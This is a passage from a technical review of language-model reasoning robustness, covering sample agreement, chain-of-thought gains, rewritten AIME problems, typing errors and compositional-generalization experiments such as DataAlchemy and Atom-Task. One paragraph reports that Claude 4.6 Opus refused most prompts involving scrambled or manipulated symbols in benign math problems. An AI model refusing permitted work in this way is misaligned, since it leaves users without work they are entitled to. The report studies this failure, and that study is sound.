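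*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how agreement among samples relates to correctness on GPQA and competition mathematics, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Majority votes with more agreement were more often correct in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller check on newer models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, found error rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same level of agreement. Ding acknowledges that some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key.

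*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared ways of training a model on its own outputs and found that they differed in how often the model's samples agreed strongly on a wrong answer to out-of-distribution problems. An agreement threshold that works for one version of a model may therefore fail for the next.

Agreement is a better guide to whether more sampling is worthwhile. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes raised the average accuracy of four recent model configurations by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions. Low agreement also indicates that a single answer could easily have been different. A user needs some solved problems of the new kind to estimate how likely a high-agreement answer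 is to be right.

Without solved problems, a user can still change the question and check whether the answer stays the same. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote fell from 50% to 29%, and the winning answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Some of the original agreement evidently came from a bias toward certain letters.

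Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because models share mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of their shared questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Rewording the question can miss errors too. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the answers were at least 80% consistent across rewordings.

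## Competition math problems rewritten to test reasoning models

Many current models reason in writing even without being asked, so researchers learn less than they did in 2022 by comparing prompts that ask for written reasoning with prompts that don't. They increasingly change the problem instead of the prompt. Competition mathematics suits this approach because its problems take many steps and a program can check the answers.

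### How much a step-by-step instruction still adds

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
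| Eight demonstrations with GSM8K's human-written solutions | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight demonstrations with the model's own solutions | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |

The instruction raised accuracy by about 2 points for Qwen and for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, and by 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gives an answer before working it out. Human-written demonstrations lowered Mathstral's accuracy by nearly 11 points, while demonstrations using its own solutions barely lowered it, so the drop probably came from imitating an unfamiliar style. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found traditional worked examples largely ineffective for the open models of its time.

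The result for Qwen is less clear than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. They put its best score with human-written demonstrations at 83.4%, but their table includes a score of 87.6%, only a point below its score when given the problem alone. Qwen's score also depends heavily on the scoring method. With one demonstration, it scored 3.0% when a program looked for the demonstration's answer format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number.

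Models may reason in writing without being told to, so a small gain from the chain-of-thought instruction doesn't mean that written reasoning adds little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the "direct answer" condition. They compared chain of thought with two kinds of direct answer: a requested answer, where they asked for the final answer without working, and a forced answer, where they wrote the opening of the reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

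The commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. The test used 398 problems from MATH-500. The difference arises because 79% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and many of those contained working. If w is the share of long answers, and long answers are as accurate as chain of thought, then

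gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

which gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The instruction has lost most of its value for this model, but the reasoning has not.

The same problem affects measurements of demonstrations. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open models on GSM8K with five demonstrations that contained only answers. The demonstrations lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the researchers requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points when they forced answers. The demonstrations also cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%, so some of the apparent harm may come from discouraging the models from reasoning.

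Ordinary competition problems no longer distinguish the leading models well. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.13% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.67% on Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026). Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

### Thirteen reversible rewrites of AIME problems

Golikov and colleagues built their Robust Reasoning Benchmark from the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. It has 13 rewrites in four groups.

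| What changes | Rewrites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Double negation, opposites, wrappers | "2(number)", with a note that this means "number" |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternating lines, words or symbols | "Let Let p ABCD be be the a" |
| Order | Reversed sentences, words, or letters within each word | "eht tsael emirp" |
| Position on a grid | Zigzag, edge of a rectangle, horizontal snake, vertical snake | Worked below |

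Each prompt explained how to undo the rewrite, except for double negation, which needs no decoding. Golikov and colleagues also removed formatting codes that could cause trouble when reversed, such as one that deletes the preceding character. They made the same edits to the original problems, so the edits do not contribute to the accuracy gap.

The question "What is 6 times 7?" can be written into a three-row grid, with dots for spaces. The horizontal snake fills the first row from left to right, the second from right to left, and the third from left to right. The vertical snake goes down the first column, up the second, and so on.

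| | Horizontal snake | Vertical snake |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | `What.i` | `Wisim?` |
| Row 2 | `it.6.s` | `h..te7` |
| Row 3 | `mes.7?` | `at6.s.` |

The horizontal and vertical snake grids contain the same 18 characters, and a person can decode either by hand. Every other row of the horizontal grid reads normally, while the vertical grid breaks up every word. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, scored 16% and about 1%. The math is the same in both versions, so the difference in scores must come from decoding.

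Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, giving the three commercial models 8 attempts per problem and the five open models 16. Averaged over the 13 rewrites, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3-30B, 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 53% for Nemotron-7B. These are probably relative drops rather than percentage points, because the largest drop for an open model on a single rewrite was 100%, which in points would require a perfect score on the original problems.

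They conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting, but the errors support a narrower claim. All the models handled the word substitutions relatively well, while the open ones all lost accuracy when the text was put in reverse order or laid out on a grid. Qwen3-30B and a distilled DeepSeek model scored 0% when two problems alternated symbol by symbol. These models clearly struggle to reassemble text from single characters. To find out whether they also get worse at the mathematics, one would have to ask for the decoded problem alone and score it separately.

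Answer lengths give some further evidence. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved nothing. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so reaching it may explain many of these failures. Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so at most about 40% of its attempts can have reached the limit. It usually stopped before the limit without a correct answer.

Claude 4.6 Opus failed for a different reason. It refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Suppose a model solves 97% of the original problems, refuses half of the rewritten ones and solves 94% of the rest. Its accuracy on the rewritten problems is 47%, which is 50 points lower than on the originals. If it had attempted the problems it refused, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 47% to 97%.

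Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training leads Claude to treat scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its safeguards. If so, the rewrites did expose a failure under distribution shift, but it affected which requests Claude accepts.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on multi-turn science tasks. Its perturbations include pressure from an authority and confusion between correlation and causation. Claude Opus 5's scores still fell, sharply in some settings, but these perturbations test a model's judgment more than its reading of the question.

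### Several problems in one prompt

To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues also put several unaltered, unrelated problems in a single prompt. The model had to solve all of them, but only its answer to the last one was scored. They raised the token limit to 128,000 and accepted the correct answer to the last problem anywhere among the model's final answers, in case the model worked out of order.

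All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models held up better, though Golikov and colleagues tested them only on prompts with one or four problems. Users can easily create this kind of distribution shift by pasting a whole worksheet into a prompt.

Golikov and colleagues attribute the loss to "intra-query attention dilution", meaning that the model's earlier reasoning draws attention away from the current problem. They measured attention in some of the open models while the models solved a fourth problem. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the first three problems and their solutions.

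That is less than it may seem, because if all four problems and solutions were equally long, the first three would make up at least three-quarters of that text, so the models were already ignoring most of it. The measurement doesn't show that this attention caused the errors. A model might instead work less carefully on each problem when it has four to solve. Replacing the earlier problems with unrelated text of the same length could test this.

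### Templates for olympiad problems

Rewording a problem can lower accuracy even though the model has nothing to decode. *Magenta* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase every problem of the 2026 AIME. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B, a difference of one problem out of 30, and from 80.0% to 70.0% for K2-Horizon-7B, a difference of three. With proof checking in Lean, both models solved every problem in both wordings. *Magenta* acknowledges that changing the numbers would be a stronger test, because a memorized answer would no longer help.

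Štefánik and colleagues prepared such a test for the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, whose "robust" and "spurious" labels depend on whether a model still solves a problem after it changes. Mathematicians turned olympiad problems into templates, as GSM-Symbolic did for grade-school ones. One template describes a triangle ABC with blanks for the side lengths and asks for a length BE in lowest terms, m/n, with m + n as the answer. A short program carries out the solution, starting with the distance from C to a point X on side CA:

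CX = BC · CA / (BC + AB).

With BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, the program finds BE = 702/49, so the answer is 751. With sides of 12, 14 and 3, it finds BE = 174/235, so the answer is 409. The template also restricts the side lengths so that the same method works for every version.

GPT-5.2 always solved one triangle problem in its original wording but only 60% of the time after a rephrasing. On another problem, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. Štefánik and colleagues present these as examples of drops they found, not as averages. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, the standard error of Gemini's drop is about 21 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance. If rephrasing had no effect, GPT-5.2's four failures would all fall on the rephrased version only about 4% of the time, but a search through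 many problems and rewrites will find some results like that.

### Predicting which solved problems will break

Contestants could predict robustness from a model's internal activations or from any other measurement of the model. In a preliminary test by Štefánik and colleagues, a simple classifier based on the activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of uncertainty in the chain of thought was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ishraq and colleagues traced the 58% to choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results. The average layer scored 50.1%, and choosing the layer separately from the test gave 55.2%.

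Their own method, described in November 2026, predicts robustness from difficulty:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reasons about 497 olympiad problems, and the number of tokens it writes serves as the measure of difficulty. No robustness labels are needed.
2. For each model in the contest, a linear formula learns to predict that number from the model's activations as it reads the problem.
3. If the predicted number for a new problem is below a threshold, the method labels the solution robust.

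| Method | Published cases, small models (34) | Hidden cases, small models (14) | Hidden cases, main track (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer per model | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Length of the problem's text | 24 | | 12 |
| Predicted difficulty | 28 | 10 | 14 |

The lead on the hidden cases is only one or two problems. The results on the published cases look better, but Ishraq and colleagues had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. The relationship reversed on a separate set of MATH problems, where the probability that the method rated a random robust problem as easier than a random spurious one was 35%, compared with 88% on the olympiad problems.

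They offer a plausible explanation for the reversal. On MATH, the label depended mostly on whether the model could still solve a problem after its story was changed to a different subject. On the olympiad problems, it depended most often on the added contradictory premise described in the first section. A predictor trained on one kind of shift can therefore fail on the other, even though both datasets use the same two labels. An earlier method of theirs, based on how familiar the model was with the problem text, did very well in offline tests but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

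Ishraq and colleagues also tested two of the models on contradictory versions of easier competition problems. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and it gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B used up its 16,000 tokens in 79% of attempts. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports the same weakness on SOOHAK, a set of new problems by mathematicians. Contest problems almost always have an answer, so training on them probably gives models little practice in checking the premises.

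### Typing errors

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of typing errors that users make by accident. The study altered one letter or digit in 10% of the words of each prompt, swapping it with its neighbour or replacing it with one from an adjacent key. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model and method | Clean | Swapped characters | Adjacent keys |
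|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 42 | 40 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 90 | 70 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97 | 82 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 96 | 73 | 87 |

Chain of thought widened the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy on clean problems and on problems with swapped characters from 2 points to 20, but it also raised accuracy on the swapped-character problems by 30 points. It is therefore still the better choice for prompts with typing errors. With the study's standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 85% on clean problems, presumably because it wrote out its steps without being told to. If so, most of the rise from 42% to 90% on clean problems came from removing a restriction on writing out steps, as with the requested and forced answers above.

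Zhu and colleagues trace the errors to the way models divide text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into rare fragments. Fillers such as "um" lengthen the prompt without breaking up words, and they had almost no effect. In tests with 1,000 problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers and to 56.9% with swapped characters.

Some of the loss in mathematics has a simpler explanation, which is that character swaps can change the numbers in a problem. If a swap turns 14 into 41, the new number is still sensible, so no reader could tell that the problem originally said 14. A model that solves the altered problem correctly is then marked wrong. Across four open models, 77% of previously solved problems failed when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it did not. Many of these altered problems therefore no longer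 have the original answer, although the 33% failure rate shows that misspelled words matter too.

Reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 more fragile. Averaged over four benchmarks, adjacent-key errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 points with it off. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought carries an early misreading through more steps, but they did not examine the chains to check this. On GSM8K alone, the 9-point difference between the two modes with swapped characters has a standard error of about 6 points, assuming the runs are independent.

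Correcting the text first did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's loss from adjacent-key errors on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, but increased the loss from swapped characters. When the model corrected its own prompt, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

### A bound on how input changes spread

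Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, study the opposite possibility, that more reasoning steps dampen a change in the input. They treat a chain of thought as a repeated calculation, hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), where x is the input, hₖ is the model's internal state after step k, and h₀ = 0. Suppose the input changes by δ, and let εₖ be the resulting change in the state. They assume that each step passes on at most a fraction γ < 1 of the previous change and adds at most C times the change in the input:

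‖εₖ‖ ≤ γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + C‖δ‖.

After many steps, the limit on the right approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). If the final answer stays the same as long as the state changes by no more than R, the model can therefore tolerate any input change up to

‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ)/C,

however long it reasons.

Wang and colleagues' argument establishes that the effect of an input change stays limited if the assumption about γ holds. It doesn't support their conclusions that more steps reduce the effect and that they can never remove it. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and an input change of size 1, the upper bound on the effect is 1 after the first step, 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it approaches 2. The bound rises because every step reads the changed input again. An upper bound also can't prove that some effect remains, since the true effect could be far below it, or even zero.

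Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning somewhat reduces the effect of changing the instructions. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions under many different instructions and measured how widely the answers varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MATH, the variation was 0.475 for Llama 2, which has no reasoning training, and 0.097 for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. When they asked for between 1 and 16 steps, the variation fell as the number of steps rose and then levelled off. The models didn't always write the number of steps requested, so Wang and colleagues counted the actual steps. The averages also combine models that differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

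These inputs differed only in the instructions around the question. A model can therefore reach the same answer by working from the same facts, which it can't do after a typing error has changed one of the numbers.

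## Small models trained from scratch to reason in steps

Researchers can generate the training data themselves, as in the regression experiments, but with the intermediate steps written out. They then know what the model practised and can test it on familiar steps in a combination it has never seen.

Two papers report nearly opposite results on such tests. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on pairs of letter operations in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Exact-match accuracy fell from 100% to 0.01% on a new pair. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. The model solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems even when one operation had appeared only by itself in training.

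### Two operations on strings of letters

Each problem in DataAlchemy, Zhao and colleagues' test environment, consists of a string of letters and a list of operations. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. The model applies the first operation, writes the resulting string and the remaining operation, and then gives the answer.

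| Operations on APPLE | After the first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| F2, then F1 | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| F1 twice | NCCYR | APPLE |
| F2 twice | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The first two rows end in the same answer because the order of replacing and moving the letters doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-style models on some of these four combinations and tested them on another.

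| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except F2 twice | F2 twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except F1 twice | F1 twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1, then F2 | F2, then F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2, then F1 | F1, then F2 | 0% | 100% |

In one published output, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly applied F1 to get UHFC, but then named F2 as the remaining operation and correctly applied that instead, answering HFCU.

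The 0.01% accuracy does not show any success, because F1 and F2 give the same output for a few strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model that confuses them still gets this string right. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. The models therefore probably made the same substitution on every string.

In the last two rows of the table, the models applied the operations in the order they were trained on and reached the right answer by the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string, to remove this coincidence. Reversing and then shifting usually gives a different result from shifting and then reversing. A model trained on one order of F2 and F3 scored 0% on the other, for both the steps and the answer.

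Models trained on three of the four combinations of F2 and F3 correctly answered 9% to 10% of the problems with the fourth. Zhao and colleagues count this as failure too. But shifting and reversing give the same result for only 3.8% of four-letter strings, so confusing the two operations doesn't explain all of the correct answers.

A very small amount of new data repaired the original failure. Accuracy rose quickly once the missing combination made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which is about 70 examples if that share refers to all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But so few examples could hardly have taught the model F1 and F2 from scratch. More likely, it already knew both operations and only needed to learn that F1 can follow F1.

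### Other lengths and altered prompts

Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. In one case, a model had to apply F1 and then F2 to IGLLQ. The correct answer is TYYDV, but the model wrote TYYV, the correct answer for the first four letters alone.

Training on a single length makes this error likely. If every string has four letters, "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" give the same result. The training data therefore fits both rules, just as the demonstrations Mueller and colleagues chose fitted two grammatical rules. Zhao and colleagues improved performance on other lengths by joining the training texts and cutting them into segments, which exposed the model to more varied lengths. Padding short texts with blank tokens did not help.

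The number of operations had a similar effect. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps. Given a single operation, one model added extra letters to its reasoning, apparently to match the length of a two-step solution. When the training data mixed problems with different numbers of steps, accuracy on each kind depended on its share of the mix.

In the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens, deleted tokens or replaced them. Accuracy fell as the share of altered tokens rose, and insertions did the most damage. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since no solver can apply F1 to a letter that a meaningless token has replaced. Changes to the letters and operations reduced accuracy more than changes elsewhere in the prompt.

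### Objections to the mirage

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that these results are weak evidence about reasoning models. The DataAlchemy model had about 600,000 parameters, by Goedecke's estimate, while useful written reasoning appeared only in far larger models. Reasoning models also often write "wait" and try another approach, but a DataAlchemy model has only one procedure to follow and wasn't trained to backtrack. Goedecke calls this computation, not reasoning, and also objects that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also rely on familiar patterns and do worse outside their own field.

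In the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues answer the objection about model size fairly well. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy problems.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
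| Combination with an unknown operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, after fine-tuning on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after fine-tuning on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of tokens altered | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% of tokens altered | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The third row is weak evidence for the paper's thesis. If F2 never appears in training, the training data can't show what F2 does, so a perfect reasoner would also fail. The same applies to a test in which a model trained on the letters A to M had to transform N to Z, because nothing in its training showed which letters should replace the new ones.

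The revision does not resolve the point about backtracking, because the larger models were given the same task. The missing comparison with people matters less here, since anyone who could carry out F1 and F2 could surely carry out F1 twice.

Another problem is that two operations give only four ordered pairs, so leaving out "F1 twice" means that F2 follows F1 in every training example that starts with F1. A model can then ignore the second operation in the prompt whenever the first is F1 and never make a mistake in training. HANS exposed this kind of shortcut in BERT. Larger models learn this one just as easily, so the similar results across sizes don't show that models in general can't combine operations.

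These models also learned F1 and F2 from thousands of training examples, not from instructions or demonstrations in a prompt. The fine-tuned models were trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples. Training this long on a few combinations may have taught them to ignore the part of the prompt that never mattered during training. The result therefore applies to narrow training and does not measure what the same models could do if a prompt explained the two operations.

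The experiments in Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) show that a narrowly trained model can write a correct intermediate step and then do something the prompt did not ask for, or reach the right answer through the wrong steps. Adding parameters does not prevent this. The experiments don't show that written reasoning fails in general under distribution shift, because they barely vary the training conditions that would help it succeed. The version published at a computational linguistics conference in July still calls chain of thought a "brittle mirage", which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

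### Why familiar steps can produce an unfamiliar solution

Zhao and colleagues support their thesis with a bound on the expected loss on test problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how different the training and test problems are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the tested combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound allows everything from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

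Liang and colleagues compare the steps of a solution instead of whole problems. A problem with a new list of operations may be out-of-distribution, while every step in its solution is in-distribution. Their argument is about the first mistake:

1. The model starts from the correct state, meaning the current string and the operations still to do.
2. As long as it makes no mistake, each new state is exactly the one that a correct solution would contain.
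3. The first mistake must therefore happen in a correct state. If such states are familiar from training, the error rate on familiar steps limits how often this happens.

Let εᵢ be the probability that the model gets step i wrong when it starts from the correct state. For a solution with T steps, the argument gives

P(wrong answer) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

If each of nine steps has an error rate of 1%, at most 9% of the answers are wrong. This limit is the sum of the steps' error rates, and it holds even if errors tend to occur together. If the errors are independent, as the earlier formula pⁿ assumes, 8.6% of the answers are wrong.

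Language models train on a loss, not an error rate, so Liang and colleagues convert one into the other. A model that always writes the likeliest token makes a mistake only if it gave the correct token a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2. If a step has k tokens, its average loss is at least (log 2)/k. This leads to

R_final ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

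where Rᵢ is the expected loss at step i and R_final is the expected loss on the final answer.

The factor in front doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it can be large. Under the paper's assumptions it is always more than 2k, where k is the number of tokens per step, so it exceeds 20 for steps of ten tokens. Even in the most favourable case, five such steps with an average loss of 0.01 each would give a bound of about 1, not far below the largest possible loss of about 1.4. The bound explains why composition can work but does not predict the accuracy of a real model.

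Reasoning in steps also allows errors to accumulate. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which one wrong step makes every later step wrong, and the final loss grows in proportion to the summed loss of the steps, so a better proof could not rule out this growth for all tasks.

### The √(T/n) term and shifted steps

A researcher can only estimate a step's true error rate from the errors on a finite number of training examples. With n examples for each step, the estimate is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n. Allowing for the worst case at each of T steps separately would give a total uncertainty of order T/√n.

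Liang and colleagues obtain √(T/n) instead of T/√n because the same model handles every step. The researcher can therefore pool all nT examples, and chance errors in different directions partly cancel. For nine steps with 900 examples each, √(T/n) is 0.1, while T/√n is 0.3. If a problem has four times as many steps, √(T/n) doubles, while T/√n quadruples.

This slower growth requires n examples for every step. If the total number of examples N is fixed, longer solutions leave fewer examples per step, and the term becomes T/√N, which grows in proportion to length. The term covers only the uncertainty from limited data. The sum of the step losses is added to it and can grow with T no matter how much data there is.

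The steps themselves can also shift. A model may have practised an operation on short strings and then have to apply it to long ones. For this case, Liang and colleagues add

Σᵢ discᵢ, with discᵢ = the largest |R_test,i(ψ) − R_train,i(ψ)| for any model ψ in the class,

inside the sum that the factor multiplies. Each discᵢ is the most that the loss at step i could differ between the training and test versions of that step. For a model that training has chosen to minimize the loss, the bound includes this term twice.

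*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses an example to prove that a low average error on single steps does not guarantee success on the whole task. The task is to build a list by inserting the numbers 1 to T one after another. Suppose a model performs every insertion correctly except the last. If the single-step test covers all T insertions equally, the model's average error is 1/T, or 1% for a list of 100 numbers, but it fails every time it has to build the whole list.

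This agrees with the bound of Liang and colleagues, because an average error of 1% per step adds up to 100% over 100 steps. So a good score on random single steps can't guarantee success at every length. One also needs to know how well the training data covers the states that arise along the way.

DataAlchemy's main failure is a case of shifted steps. Suppose a model trained without "F1 twice" receives APPL and the list "F1, F1". Its first step should be to apply F1 and copy the remaining F1. Its training included applying F1 to APPL, but never with a second F1 remaining. The first step is therefore out-of-distribution, and the theory does not guarantee that the model will get it right.

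### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues tested their account on Atom-Task, a benchmark that uses strings made from six Greek letters. It has five operations: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), duplicate every letter, remove neighbouring duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. For example, duplicating, reversing and swapping turns αγ into ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ. At each step, the model writes out the remaining operations, the current string and the result.

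Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which already had ordinary pretraining, on sets of about 5,000 steps in total, arranged either as single steps or as chains. They tested it on 500 problems of each length and averaged the results over three runs. The table also gives the implied accuracy per step, calculated as in the section on longer problems.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
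|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Implied accuracy per step | 97.2% | 91.2% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Implied accuracy per step | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Implied accuracy per step | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

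Models trained on short chains solved most problems up to three times as long with written steps, but accuracy collapsed without the steps. The five-step chains in the third training set used at most two different operations each, so training did not cover long chains as varied as those in the test.

Training on single steps is closest to the situation the theory describes, and it gave the worst results with written steps. The implied accuracy per step also fell in every row, so errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain the decline. The states in long problems were probably less familiar. Three duplications can make a string eight times as long, and a model trained only on single steps may never have seen such a string. Such a model has also had no practice continuing after its own first step.

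In the test most similar to DataAlchemy's new combinations, one operation had appeared in training only as a single step, never within a chain.

| Operation missing from the training chains | 3 steps | 9 steps | 9 steps, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 87.1% | 5.5% |
| Move first letter to the end | 96.5% | 80.1% | 9.7% |
| Remove duplicates | 97.9% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 66.7% | 3.4% |

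Accuracy for swapping letters was 70.7% at nine steps. These training sets were somewhat larger, with 7,800 steps. If the test problems use all five operations equally often, about half of the three-step problems don't contain the missing operation, compared with only 13% of the nine-step problems. The nine-step results are therefore the better evidence, and they show that the model could usually fit an operation it had practised alone into a long chain.

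The model could have learned a shortcut from this training data too, stopping after the isolated operation because nothing ever followed it. It mostly didn't, perhaps because chains of the other four operations had taught it to follow the written list.

### Writing out the current state

The theory assumes that the written state contains everything needed for the next step. To test this, Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the intermediate steps. The model could still look back at the original list, but it had to infer its position in it.

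| Average over the five training sets with a missing operation | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state written out | 96.9% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| Part of the state left out | 95.6% | 89.3% | 67.6% |

Leaving out part of the state had little effect on short problems but lowered accuracy by 18 points at seven steps. The results also became less stable. When swapping was the missing operation, seven-step accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs. Least-to-most prompting probably helped with long lists of words for a similar reason, since each prompt repeated the answer so far.

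Solved examples in the prompt made a smaller difference. The main results used one. For the model trained on three-step chains, seven-step accuracy was 82.5% with no examples, 88.9% with one, 90.9% with two and 89.9% with three, so most of the ability evidently came from the training rather than the prompt.

Using all 1,666 three-step chains instead of a tenth of them also reduced the error rate on seven-step problems from 41.3% to 11.1%, a factor of 3.7. The √(T/n) term alone would shrink by a factor of 3.2. But the error on three-step problems fell by a factor of 12, so the experiment agrees with the direction of the theory without confirming the rate. The faster improvement doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only an upper bound on the error.

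Faulty training steps did little harm. When Liang and colleagues corrupted or deleted parts of 20% of the steps in the three-step training chains, accuracy on seven-step problems was 90.7%, about the same as with clean data. Wang and colleagues also found in 2022 that false arithmetic in demonstrations lowered accuracy only slightly. Occasional errors in the training chains seem to do less harm than consistently leaving out a combination.

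### Tests on GSM8K

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested them on GSM8K. For three of the training sets, they chose problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer.

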